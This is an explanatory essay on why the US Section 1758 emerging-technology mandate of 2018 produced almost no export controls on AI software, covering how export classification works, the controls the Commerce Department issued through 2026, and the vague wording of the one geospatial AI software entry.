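# Why the 2018 emerging technology mandate produced so few controls on artificial intelligence

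## What the 2018 law required and how an export control works

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreign customers. The United States has had a comprehensive peacetime system of them since 1949. Part of that system covers weapons, and the rest covers "dual-use" items, which are civilian products that also have military applications, such as machine tools and computer chips. In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gave the dual-use rules a permanent legal basis. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had kept the rules in force under emergency powers. Most of the act wrote existing practice into law, but Section 1758 added a new requirement. It directed the executive branch to identify the "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to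 national security, and the Commerce Department to control their export.

Artificial intelligence (AI) was an obvious candidate, and Commerce put it on its first list of technologies to consider three months later. Eight years on, only one of the Section 1758 controls that Commerce lists on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page is aimed at AI software. That control covered a narrow kind of program that automates the analysis of satellite and similar images, and it expired in January 2023. Part of the explanation is that Congress did not change export control procedures that existed well before 2018.

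### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the dual-use export rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most US exports fall under the EAR, but very few need a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular export. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), items on the control list made up 13.7% of US exports by value in 2019, but only 0.4% of exports, worth $6.3 billion, required a licence. BIS reviewed about 33,000 applications for physical goods that year. It approved 85% of them, denied a little over 1%, and returned the rest because they were incomplete or the exporter had not needed a licence.

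Whether an item is controlled depends mainly on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). As the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains on its *Classify your item* page, the code consists of a digit from 0 to 9 for the broad category, a letter from A to E for the type of item, and three digits for the specific entry. In 3A001, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. The E in 3E001 stands for technology, which in export law means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Entries tend to be precise. For example, one line that BIS counts among its Section 1758 controls covers microwave transistors with a peak output above 5 watts at frequencies above 8.5 and up to 31.8 gigahertz. An engineer can quickly tell from a part's data sheet whether it is on the list.

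Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. These reasons and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence, so the same transistor may need one for some countries but not others. To classify a product, a company can ask the manufacturer, work it out itself, or request a ruling from BIS. The first two methods don't involve BIS, so entries must be clear enough for people outside the agency to apply.

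A product that falls under the EAR but matches no entry on the Commerce Control List goes into a residual class called EAR99. Sellers usually need no licence to export an EAR99 item, but they may need one if the destination is embargoed or the regulations restrict the buyer or the use. Some knowledge is not subject to the EAR, chiefly information that its owner has published and the results of fundamental research.

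If a US company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the EAR treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this a deemed export. Under its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the company needs a licence whenever sending the same material to that country would require one. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. It also exempts lawful permanent residents ("green card" holders).

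According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc*, Intevac, a manufacturer in Santa Clara, California, gave a Russian engineer on its staff a login to a server that held drawings, blueprints and part numbers for a product used in making hard disk drives. The drawings fell under 3E001, so the company needed an export licence before the engineer could open them. It would not have needed one if they had been EAR99. Intevac applied for a licence in June 2007, but the engineer's access continued while the application was pending, and BIS counted three further violations over that summer. BIS granted the licence in September. Seven years later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) announced a $115,000 settlement, which also covered a file that an employee of Intevac's Chinese subsidiary had opened from abroad. The company neither admitted nor denied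 the charges.

For a firm whose main asset is know-how, then, a new entry on the list reaches hiring and server permissions as well as sales.

### Section 1758, clause by clause

Section 1758 is now section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It requires the President to identify the technologies through a "regular, ongoing interagency process" that includes the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and other relevant agencies. In practice, BIS leads the process. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a client alert by a team that included Kevin Wolf, a former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, notes that some earlier proposals would have let the Defense Department or another single agency nominate technologies and have them controlled. Congress chose to involve all the agencies instead, but gave them neither a deadline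 nor a way to break a tie.

The agencies may pick only technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and not already subject to certain other controls, such as those on weapons or nuclear equipment. Akin Gump interprets "essential" as a real limit, because export statutes since 1949 had also allowed controls for foreign policy reasons and to prevent shortages at home, and because some participants in the debate had wanted controls for purely economic ends. But Fergusson and colleagues point out that ECRA is the first export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as a component of national security, so the limit may be softer than Akin Gump suggests.

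Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational". The law's two conditions concern how much a technology matters and how other laws treat it, so an official can apply them without knowing whether a technology is emerging because it is new, because it is immature, or because its military use is uncertain. BIS eventually stopped trying to separate the two words and, as Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update* explains, now uses the term "Section 1758 technologies".

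In their search the agencies must draw on four kinds of information:

- public sources;
- classified material, including what the Director of National Intelligence supplies;
- what the government learns when it reviews foreign investments;
- advice from BIS's technical advisory committees, which bring in experts from industry and universities.

Congress asked one of those committees to look five or ten years ahead and to meet at least every 120 days.

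The agencies must then weigh three factors: how far foreign countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. No single factor rules out a control. Akin Gump notes that the agencies may still control a technology that exists overseas, but it calls the factor about domestic development "a high bar" for any control that the United States imposes alone. The firm told its clients that a comment calling a technology "widely available" would not persuade the agencies, but that one naming a foreign supplier and attaching its brochure might.

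The Section 1758 process must include a period of public notice and comment, which makes it slower than ordinary export rulemaking, where BIS can skip that step. When BIS extended the suspension of another rule in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relied on a different section of ECRA, which lets the agency issue a final rule without prior notice. Akin Gump argues that the administration could have controlled the same technologies without Section 1758. On that reading, Congress ordered an effort to control them and set standards for it, but BIS already had the necessary powers.

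Once the process has identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on it. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but "appropriate" leaves the Secretary much discretion. The duty starts only after identification, so if the agencies identify no technologies, the Secretary has no duty to control any. In November 2018, BIS used a weaker verb, writing that the section "authorizes" Commerce to act.

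The controls can be temporary. BIS can tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transfer, and Akin Gump saw this as a way to stop a single worrying joint venture without restricting a whole field. For lasting controls, Commerce sets the level of control after considering which countries it already restricts, who would use the technology and for what.

Commerce must, however, at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. *US Department of Commerce Solicits Comments Regarding Emerging Technologies* (Leiter and Vieira, 2018), written for clients of the law firm Skadden, noted that China was under an arms embargo, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) still lists it as under one. This minimum has a large effect when combined with the deemed export rule. If Commerce listed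 a method of training AI systems, every US company that used it would need a licence, or an exception, before a Chinese citizen without a green card could work on the controlled part, even in an office in California. Chinese nationals already accounted for about 44% of the deemed export applications that BIS reviewed in 2019, by Fergusson and colleagues' count.

Some exceptions are mandatory. Commerce may not use the section to control informational materials that Congress protects under its emergency-powers law, or anything else whose export another statute forbids it to regulate. Other exceptions are optional, and allow Commerce to spare ordinary business:

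- the sale of a finished product, with the know-how that goes with it, to the seller's normal run of customers;
- integration and similar services that a seller generally offers with its products;
- the transfer of equipment, and instructions for running it, if the recipient could not use it to make critical technologies;
- purchases from a foreign supplier that gains no wider rights to the American technology;
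- contributions to industry standards bodies.

Akin Gump infers that Congress was more concerned with the know-how a foreign country could use to build a product than with the product itself. A machine tool is easy to separate from the know-how needed to build it, but software often isn't, since a customer who has the source code has both.

The law also requires the State Department to propose each identified technology to the international groups that keep common control lists. Every 180 days, Commerce must report its actions to eight congressional committees, four in each chamber, and to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Akin Gump expected these reports to keep the subject a high priority for the administration then in office and later ones.

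### The link to foreign investment

Section 1758 exists because of CFIUS, a panel of government departments that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), a companion law enacted the same day as ECRA, reformed CFIUS. As first introduced, the FIRRMA bill would also have let CFIUS review American companies' deals abroad, such as a joint venture in which an American firm gives its intellectual property to a foreign partner. The main concern behind the bill was China.

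According to Akin Gump, critics persuaded Congress over many hearings that having CFIUS review joint ventures would catch both too much and too little. The committee would have had to review many harmless ventures, yet a foreign buyer could still have bought the same technology in an ordinary sale, which CFIUS would never have seen. Congress therefore turned to export controls, which apply to a technology whatever form the deal takes. Edward Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told colleagues in April 2018 that the bill closed gaps through which AI and advanced semiconductors could reach Beijing.

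The two laws still share a definition. FIRRMA widened CFIUS's powers over companies that deal in "critical technologies", and the regulation that defines the term, reproduced in eCFR's *Critical technologies*, has six parts. Five refer to existing lists, including those for weapons, nuclear equipment and dangerous pathogens, and much of the Commerce Control List. The sixth covers technologies that Commerce controls under Section 1758. Listing a technology therefore affects investment as well as exports. A foreign investor in a company that makes it faces closer scrutiny and, as Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018) warned, might have to declare the investment to the government.

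Fergusson and colleagues report complaints from members of Congress that slow progress on the list was hampering CFIUS. But a loosely worded entry for AI would have exposed many start-ups with foreign backers to CFIUS review, which gave industry another reason to fight over the wording.

### The notice of November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took its first public step on 19 November 2018 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for comments before drafting a rule. The notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed 14 "representative" categories of technology: AI and machine learning, hypersonic flight, quantum computing and sensing, robotics, biotechnology, brain-computer interfaces, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, 3D printing, advanced materials, surveillance tools such as faceprints, navigation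 and timing, and logistics. Crowell & Moring noted that these largely matched the categories in a report on China published earlier that year by DIUx, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies. BIS would cover foundational technologies in a separate notice later.

Under AI and machine learning BIS named eleven items.

| Item | Examples BIS gave |
|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | Brain modelling, time series prediction, classification |
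| Evolution and genetic computation | Genetic algorithms, genetic programming |
| Reinforcement learning | None |
| Computer vision | Object recognition, image understanding |
| Expert systems | Decision support, teaching systems |
| Speech and audio processing | Speech recognition and production |
| Natural language processing | Machine translation |
| Planning | Scheduling, game playing |
| Audio and video manipulation | Voice cloning, deepfakes |
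| AI cloud technologies | None |
| AI chipsets | None |

Together the items cover nearly the whole field. A chess program, a school tutoring system and software that schedules airline crews would all fit. No item in the table has a threshold like the 5 watts in the transistor entry. The items also differ in kind. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system, machine translation is a use, and a chipset is hardware.

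BIS described the categories as places to look for specific technologies that mattered to national security and that it could control without damaging American leadership in science and engineering. It did not propose to control everything in them. For the time being, it restricted them only for embargoed countries, state supporters of terrorism, and particular users and uses. It also said it did not want to control fundamental research.

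BIS asked the public seven questions. The first was how to define emerging technology, a term Congress had left undefined three months earlier. BIS also asked what criteria would identify the technologies within each category that matter to national security, where to look for them, whether it had missed any categories, how far the technologies had developed in the United States and elsewhere, and how controls would affect American technological leadership. Finally, it invited suggestions for other approaches, including at what stage of maturity a technology should become a candidate for control.

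The first round of comments could not have produced a control on its own. In *Department of Commerce Review of Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Burke, Jalinous and colleagues (2018) explained to White & Case clients that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would next have to publish a proposed rule and take a second round of comments, and might hold a hearing. BIS had allowed 30 days for the first round but moved the deadline to 10 January 2019 after requests for more time. Industry groups used the extra weeks to press for narrow controls.

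## What Commerce issued between 2018 and 2026

The comment period on the 2018 notice closed in January 2019, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first Section 1758 controls that May. BIS says it has now issued 47, and it describes 46 of them as multilateral, meaning that an international export control group restricts the same item. The United States acted alone on the other, a control on image-analysis software that has since lapsed.

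The 46 controls come from two groups. Fifteen come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree by consensus on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods. The other 31 come from the Australia Group, whose members do the same for materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

The table lists every rule in BIS's count, plus a September 2024 rule that BIS left out even though BIS cited Section 1758 in the rule's text.

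| Date | What BIS controlled | ECCN | Allied agreement | AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | High-power microwave transistors; software that restarts a chip after an electromagnetic pulse; post-quantum cryptography; deep-sea acoustic sensors; air-launch platforms for spacecraft | 3A001.b.3.f, 3D005, 5A002, 6A001.a.2.a.6, 9A004 | Wassenaar | No |
| January 2020 | Software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and similar images | 0D521 | None | Yes; expired January 2023 |
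| June 2020 | 24 chemical weapons precursors; single-use chambers for growing biological cultures | 1C350.d, 2B352.b | Australia Group | No |
| October 2020 | Machine tools that combine 3D printing with cutting; software for designing extreme ultraviolet lithography masks; technology for polishing silicon wafers; tools for extracting data from locked devices; telecommunications monitoring software for police; sub-orbital craft | 2B001, 3D003, 3E004, 5A004.b, 5D001.e, 9A515.a | Wassenaar | No |
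| October 2021 | Software for machines that build DNA and similar molecules from digital sequences | 2D352 | Australia Group | No |
| August 2022 | Gallium oxide and diamond substrates for semiconductors; design software for chips with gate-all-around transistors; pressure gain combustion technology | 3C001.e, 3C001.f, 3D006, 9E003.a.2.e | Wassenaar | Only through chips |
| January 2023 | Four marine toxins | 1C351.d | Australia Group | No |
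| September 2024 (not in BIS's count) | Quantum computers and their parts; advanced chipmaking tools; gate-all-around transistor technology; metal 3D printing equipment | Several | None in a regime, but some partner countries had similar controls | Only through chips |
| December 2024 | Automated peptide synthesisers | 2B352.k | Australia Group | No |

The total of 47 overstates the size of the programme, because BIS counted the 24 precursor chemicals separately, although they are on a single line of the Commerce Control List, and did the same with the four toxins. Counted by line, the 46 multilateral controls come to 20, which BIS issued in seven rules. The precursor chemicals, about half the total, fit none of the 14 categories that BIS set out to search in 2018.

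Section 1758 also seems to have had little influence on what went onto the list. Wassenaar members agreed on a set of changes in December 2021, according to *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, a summary of the August 2022 rule by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS said four of them met the Section 1758 criteria and published those early in an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has answered public comments. It planned to publish the rest later, so in this case the section affected the order in which BIS adopted the controls.

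### What BIS left out of its count

The largest omission from BIS's list is the September 2024 rule, which BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). BIS had named quantum computing in 2018, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Takes New Approach* noted that exporters had long expected controls on it. In the rule, BIS cited Section 1758(c)(1), which obliges the United States to propose identified technologies to the international groups. This implies that BIS regarded the items as Section 1758 technologies, yet its list has no entries between January 2023 and December 2024.

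Counting the rule would add quantum computing to the record but not AI software. The rule's closest connection to AI is gate-all-around technology, which manufacturers use to make high-performance chips for supercomputers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*.

BIS planned another batch of controls to match those of partner countries, including controls on telecommunications surveillance systems and metal powders for 3D printing. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) gave a target date of July 2025. A year later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, BIS had moved the batch to its long-term list, meaning it expected no action within twelve months.

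Biotechnology was another of the 2018 categories. In January 2025, BIS controlled two kinds of biotechnology laboratory equipment, high-parameter flow cytometers and certain mass spectrometers, again without adding them to the Section 1758 count (BIS, 2025). BIS has since put a rule on its agenda that would lift the control on the cytometers.

In a separate notice, *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021), BIS asked for public comments on controlling brain-computer interfaces, which let a person's brain signals operate a machine. A proposed rule was still on its agenda in September 2025, but BIS had withdrawn it by July 2026.

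Commerce came closest to a second AI listing in July 2024, when BIS (2024) proposed two unilateral controls on facial recognition technology as part of a package aimed at foreign security services. BIS includes neither in its count of Section 1758 controls. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which covers the main BIS actions from January 2025 to June 2026, mentions no final version of the proposal.

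BIS restricted AI in other ways. It controlled advanced chips from October 2022, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that also covered some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It never enforced that rule, and rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS's Section 1758 count includes neither the chip controls nor the control on weights.

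### Whether the geospatial control counts

The 2018 mandate has produced either one AI control or none, depending on whether one counts the January 2020 control on image-analysis software. BIS put the software in the 0Y521 series, a temporary class it created in 2012 for sensitive items that match no existing entry. The Y stands for a letter that gives the type of item, such as D for software in 0D521, and the 5 marks a control that the United States imposes alone.

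Commerce can use the class only if the Defense and State Departments agree that an item deserves control, either for foreign policy reasons or because it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. This test is looser than Section 1758's, which requires that a technology be "essential" to national security.

On the day the rule came out, Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) told clients that it was the first dual-use control written explicitly for a kind of AI software, but not a Section 1758 control. The firm's contacts for the alert included Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official. Akin Gump thought that the 0Y521 and Section 1758 powers had the same scope, since the EAR describe 0Y521 items as "typically emerging technologies". This raises the question of why BIS did not use Section 1758, which Congress had just created to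 control such technologies.

Akin Gump suspected that BIS used the 0Y521 procedure instead of Section 1758 because it was faster. The firm read Section 1758's notice and comment requirement to mean that BIS must publish a proposed rule before imposing a control. The 0Y521 procedure has no such requirement, and the software control, which covered every destination except Canada, took effect on publication. BIS did ask for comments by 6 March 2020, though the regulations did not require it to.

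Later rules only partly support this. BIS proposed controls on the marine toxins in May 2022 but did not impose them until January 2023, almost eight months later. A delay like that would have mattered if the agencies thought the software urgent. But in August 2022 BIS controlled four other Section 1758 technologies through an interim final rule, so it has not always read the duty to consult as requiring a proposed rule first. Wassenaar members had already agreed to control those four, which may have made skipping the proposal easier to defend than it would have been for a control that no other country had.

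BIS may instead have found the software while answering a company's formal request to know which export rules covered it, which is how Akin Gump says the agencies generally find 0Y521 items. If so, the control did not come from the search that Congress had ordered. BIS did not say what had prompted the rule or which security problem made it urgent.

BIS itself has leaned toward counting the control as a Section 1758 control. When it renewed the control for the second time, in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), it called the software an emerging technology and described the original rule and the first renewal as "consistent with Section 1758", which is weaker than saying it had issued them under that section. In the same notice BIS relied on a different section of ECRA to skip public comment, but this is weak evidence against counting the control, because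 the notice only extended an expiry date. BIS's current web page lists the software under the heading "Section 1758 Controls – Unilateral".

Akin Gump is right about the authority BIS used, but BIS can fairly say that Congress had this kind of software in mind. Section 1758 has produced 47 controls if this one counts and 46 if it does not. This control covered AI software and lasted three years. The other 46 are all shared with allies, and none is on AI.

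On Akin Gump's reading, no AI control has passed through the Section 1758 procedure, and the only one BIS issued came through an older procedure with fewer steps. Akin Gump expected the choice of authority to make little difference to the final control, because the government had to seek agreement abroad either way, but the choice matters more for explaining the lack of AI controls.

### Giving up on "emerging" and "foundational"

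In August 2020, BIS published the separate notice on foundational technologies that it had promised in 2018, *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies*. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* describes a working definition that seems to have guided the agency in those years, under which technologies with no ECCN were "emerging" and "foundational" ones might be those that already had an ECCN but deserved stricter control. By the middle of 2022, BIS had still not identified any foundational technologies.

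Congress was losing patience with BIS by June 2021, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accused the bureau of failing to carry out its responsibilities under ECRA.

On 23 May 2022, in its proposed rule on marine toxins, BIS stopped distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies. It argued that sorting technologies into the two classes had sometimes delayed controls, and that ECRA neither requires a definition of the terms nor treats the classes differently. From then on, it would call any technology it identified a "Section 1758 technology".

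BIS used the toxins as its example. It suggested that a foundational technology improves on something already in production, while an emerging one is still in development. The toxins occur in nature, which made them look foundational. But turning them into a weapon would require new methods and equipment to isolate and purify them, which made them look emerging. Officials could debate the label without it helping them decide whether to control the toxins.

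Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected because he feared that foundational technologies would escape control if BIS stopped looking for them as a separate category. He also reminded the agency that Congress had accepted Section 1758 in exchange for dropping CFIUS review of joint ventures abroad.

BIS hoped that the single label would speed things up, but its count gives no sign that it did. BIS issued 14 lines of multilateral controls in the three years before the announcement and six in the four and a half years since, the latest in December 2024. The comparison is rough, and counting the September 2024 rule would raise the later figure, but the argument over the two words was probably not the main thing holding BIS back. It was never an obstacle for AI, because BIS had classed the field as "emerging" from the start.

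### The rule sent for White House review in 2026

BIS's next attempt began with its regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules it plans to issue. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reported that BIS planned a proposal seeking comments on controls for Section 1758 items. The next agenda, published in September 2025, added a second entry, "Section 1758 Technologies Controls", due that December.

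BIS missed the date. On 4 June 2026 it sent the second rule, now titled "Critical Technologies Controls", to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant draft rules before publication. The 2026 agenda also lists a withdrawn rule on emerging technologies, which is probably the earlier plan to seek comments.

It is not publicly known whether the new rule covers AI. The official abstract, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026), cites Section 1758 and adds only that the rule "proposes changes based on Section 1758 technology controls", without naming any technology.

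OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists the rule as not economically significant, which suggests that it is narrow. The label means the rule's expected effect on the economy is less than $100 million a year, and a broad control on AI software would probably reach that threshold. AI remains a government priority. BIS's page reproduces an August 2026 White House list of critical technologies that includes "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy", and "super intelligence" is the term federal documents now use for AI. But the list imposes no controls.

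The type of rule is also uncertain. OIRA lists it as a final rule, and Chemical Facility Security News calls it an interim final rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a proposed rule on critical technologies that BIS expected to issue within a year. If BIS issues an interim final rule, it will have to explain how that satisfies the notice and comment requirement, which may be why it avoided using Section 1758 in 2020.

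OIRA was still reviewing the rule on 19 July 2026. BIS had announced nothing under that title in its *News and Updates* as of the latest release, on 16 November, and had added no control to its Section 1758 count since December 2024. In early December, either the review was still running or Commerce had dropped the draft without announcing it.

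## Writing a definition of AI that can be enforced

Whatever the 2026 draft covers, BIS will have to write entries that exporters can apply without asking the agency. Enforcement agents, and juries in criminal cases, will use the same wording to decide whether a shipment broke the rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* gives an example of a definition that all of these readers could apply. Entry 2A226 covers valves with a nominal size of 5 millimetres or more, a bellows seal, and a body or lining of aluminium, aluminium alloy, nickel, or an alloy that is more than 60% nickel. Engineers who disagree about whether a valve is covered can measure it and test the metal.

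The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) that researchers had no commonly accepted definition of AI and that the government had no official one. Congress had, however, written a working definition into the same defence act that contained ECRA, for a section addressed to the Defense Department. The definition, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, includes any artificial system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". An email spam filter fits that description. This does little harm in a section that guides the department's own work, but a control list entry with the same wording would make companies apply for licences to export spam filters.

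### The vagueness argument

About a year and a half after ECRA passed, Eric Hirschhorn, a lawyer who had run BIS from 2010 to 2017, argued in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* that Congress might have ordered "something approaching a null set", a category with almost nothing in it.

His example was the rule "Don't send any artificial intelligence technology to China". He wrote that Commerce could not issue such a rule without specifying particular applications and technical parameters. Otherwise, exporters would not know what they could send, and even BIS's trained agents could not tell when someone had broken the law, let alone prosecutors, judges and juries.

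Hirschhorn thought the rule would also be unconstitutional. Due process requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it demands, and he quoted the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *United States v. Davis*: "A vague law is no law at all." He also read a 2000 ruling on sanctions to mean that export controls must make clear what they allow. A company that can't tell where a ban stops will hold back lawful sales too.

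On Hirschhorn's account, BIS has to wait until people apply a new technology in fairly specific ways, because nobody can describe it precisely enough to control it before then. BIS can only watch the field, as it had done for decades, and control military uses as they become concrete. Foundational technologies, by contrast, are specific and well known, but so many countries sell them that a control may come too late. He therefore doubted that Section 1758 would produce anything much different from what the existing system would have produced.

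Hirschhorn was defending a system he had run when he wrote that it operated fairly well, but he knew the drafting problem firsthand. Many entries cover items "specially designed" for some purpose, and BIS wrote its current definition of that phrase in 2013, during a reform he helped lead. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), the drafters avoided subjective words such as "insignificant" and instead listed the minor parts they meant to exclude, such as screws and bolts.

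### How much vagueness explains

Hirschhorn's argument explains why BIS never created a control from its 2018 heading, "artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning technology". None of the eleven items under that heading, as BIS worded them, would have passed his test. His forecast has also held up fairly well. The category did not stay empty, but nearly everything in it came through the multilateral groups, as he expected.

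The difficulty of defining AI does less to explain why AI received so many fewer controls than other fields on the same list. Post-quantum cryptography and hybrid 3D-printing machines were also unsettled fields, yet BIS had controlled both by the end of 2020.

Quantum computing is the hardest case for Hirschhorn, because quantum computers had few practical uses when BIS controlled them in September 2024. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* describes entry 4A906, which starts at 34 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and depends on further conditions. BIS could count qubits without knowing what anyone would use the machine for, so it can define a technology that has no settled application, as long as there is something to measure. Even so, BIS took almost six years from its first notice to publish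 that entry, so vague wording cannot be the only cause of delay.

There is also little sign that BIS tried and failed to write entries for AI. Its published rules contain no proposed Section 1758 entry for reinforcement learning, machine translation or voice cloning, so industry never had a draft to criticize or improve.

A drafter also needs to know what harm the control is supposed to prevent. On the day of the 2018 notice, Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018) described the task as identifying undefined technologies for "non-specific national security concerns". The firm repeated the complaint in January 2020, when it wrote that BIS had published broad categories without describing a threat that existing controls failed to address. A drafter can decide whether an entry should include photographs of faces if the concern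 is foreign armies finding missile launchers in satellite photographs, but not if the concern is just "computer vision". I think the lack of a specific threat explains more of the shortage of AI controls than the difficulty of the wording does, although the two are hard to separate from outside the government.

### The geospatial entry

BIS did write one entry for AI software, 17 months after ECRA became law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI program that learns to recognise patterns in images. The training had to be for analysing geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of points with coordinates, such as a laser scanner produces. The software also had to do all four of the following:

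1. give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, so that the program collects examples of the object and examples of other things;
2. adjust the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation, so that they vary less from pixel to pixel;
3. train the network on both sets of examples;
4. use the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery by matching the "rotational pattern" of the examples with that of objects in the picture.

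An intelligence analyst might mark a few dozen lorries in satellite photographs and then have the program search a whole province for more. In an overhead image, a parked lorry can point in any direction, which is presumably why rotation appears in two of the conditions.

The table applies the conditions to four imagined products.

| Product | Marks objects on screen | Adjusts the examples | Trains the network | Matches rotation | Likely result |
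|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-image trainer with a graphical interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Controlled |
| The same code, run by typed commands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not controlled |
| Open-source library for images of any kind | No | If the user asks | Yes | If the user adds it | Not controlled |
| Car maker's tool for training on road-scanner data | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

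The software for training models on satellite images required a licence for every country except Canada, so its maker could not send even a bug fix to an existing customer in Britain without first checking whether it needed one. Akin Gump pointed out that under the deemed export rule, an employer now also needed a licence to let a non-Canadian engineer on a US work visa see the source code, even if that engineer had written it.

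Removing the interface probably takes the software out of the entry. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm with many technology clients, advised that software missing any one condition was likely outside. It also warned that if a company split a product in two, the pieces would likely still count if they met all the conditions when working together. That would cover a company that shipped the training code and a marking tool as separate downloads. It is much less clear that it would cover one that shipped only the training code to a customer who already had someone else's marking tool.

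The open-source library falls outside the control because it was built for any image, has no interface, and is published material, which the EAR do not generally cover. ArentFox Schiff's *US Issues First Unilateral Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software* (2020) noted that fundamental research would also be exempt, even if it matched the entry exactly. A competent programmer abroad could therefore use free software to build most of what BIS had controlled. Akin Gump and a Berkeley Lab staff notice, *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, both stressed that the entry covered only the software, not the technology needed to develop it. The entry therefore did not cover a written explanation of how to build such a program, although Akin Gump had earlier inferred that Congress cared more about know-how than about products.

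The car maker's position depends on what "geospatial" means, which BIS did not define. According to Akin Gump, the word might cover only images and laser scans from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or it might also cover scans from cars, crop monitoring, security cameras on buildings, or even a panoramic phone video with location data attached. Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, told clients that the rule reached some software for autonomous vehicles. Internet Association (2020), a trade group for internet companies, complained that the wording covered widely available applications with no connection to national security.

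The rule's one technical note does not settle the matter. It defines a point cloud as data points in a coordinate system, which describes a car's laser scan, but it also gives "digital surface model" as another name, a term mapmakers normally use for the shape of the ground and buildings from above.

"Rotational pattern" caused similar trouble. Akin Gump asked whether it meant that the program could compare pictures of the same object from different angles. If so, the firm suggested that commenters tell BIS whether most image-recognition software could do that, in which case the condition would exclude very little. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, by the government affairs director of SPIE, the professional society for optics, also found "geospatial imagery", "deep convolutional neural network" and "rotational normalization" undefined.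 It warned that the entry might cover two published kinds of network, RotEqNet and H-Nets, whose designs handle rotation automatically. ArentFox Schiff expected engineers to ask how many layers a network needed to count as "deep".

SPIE thought BIS had probably meant aerial imagery but warned that later officials could read the words differently. A company that guessed wrong faced a civil penalty of about $305,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilson Sonsini noted that BIS could impose the penalty without proving fault. The company could ask BIS for a ruling, but ArentFox Schiff expected a long wait.

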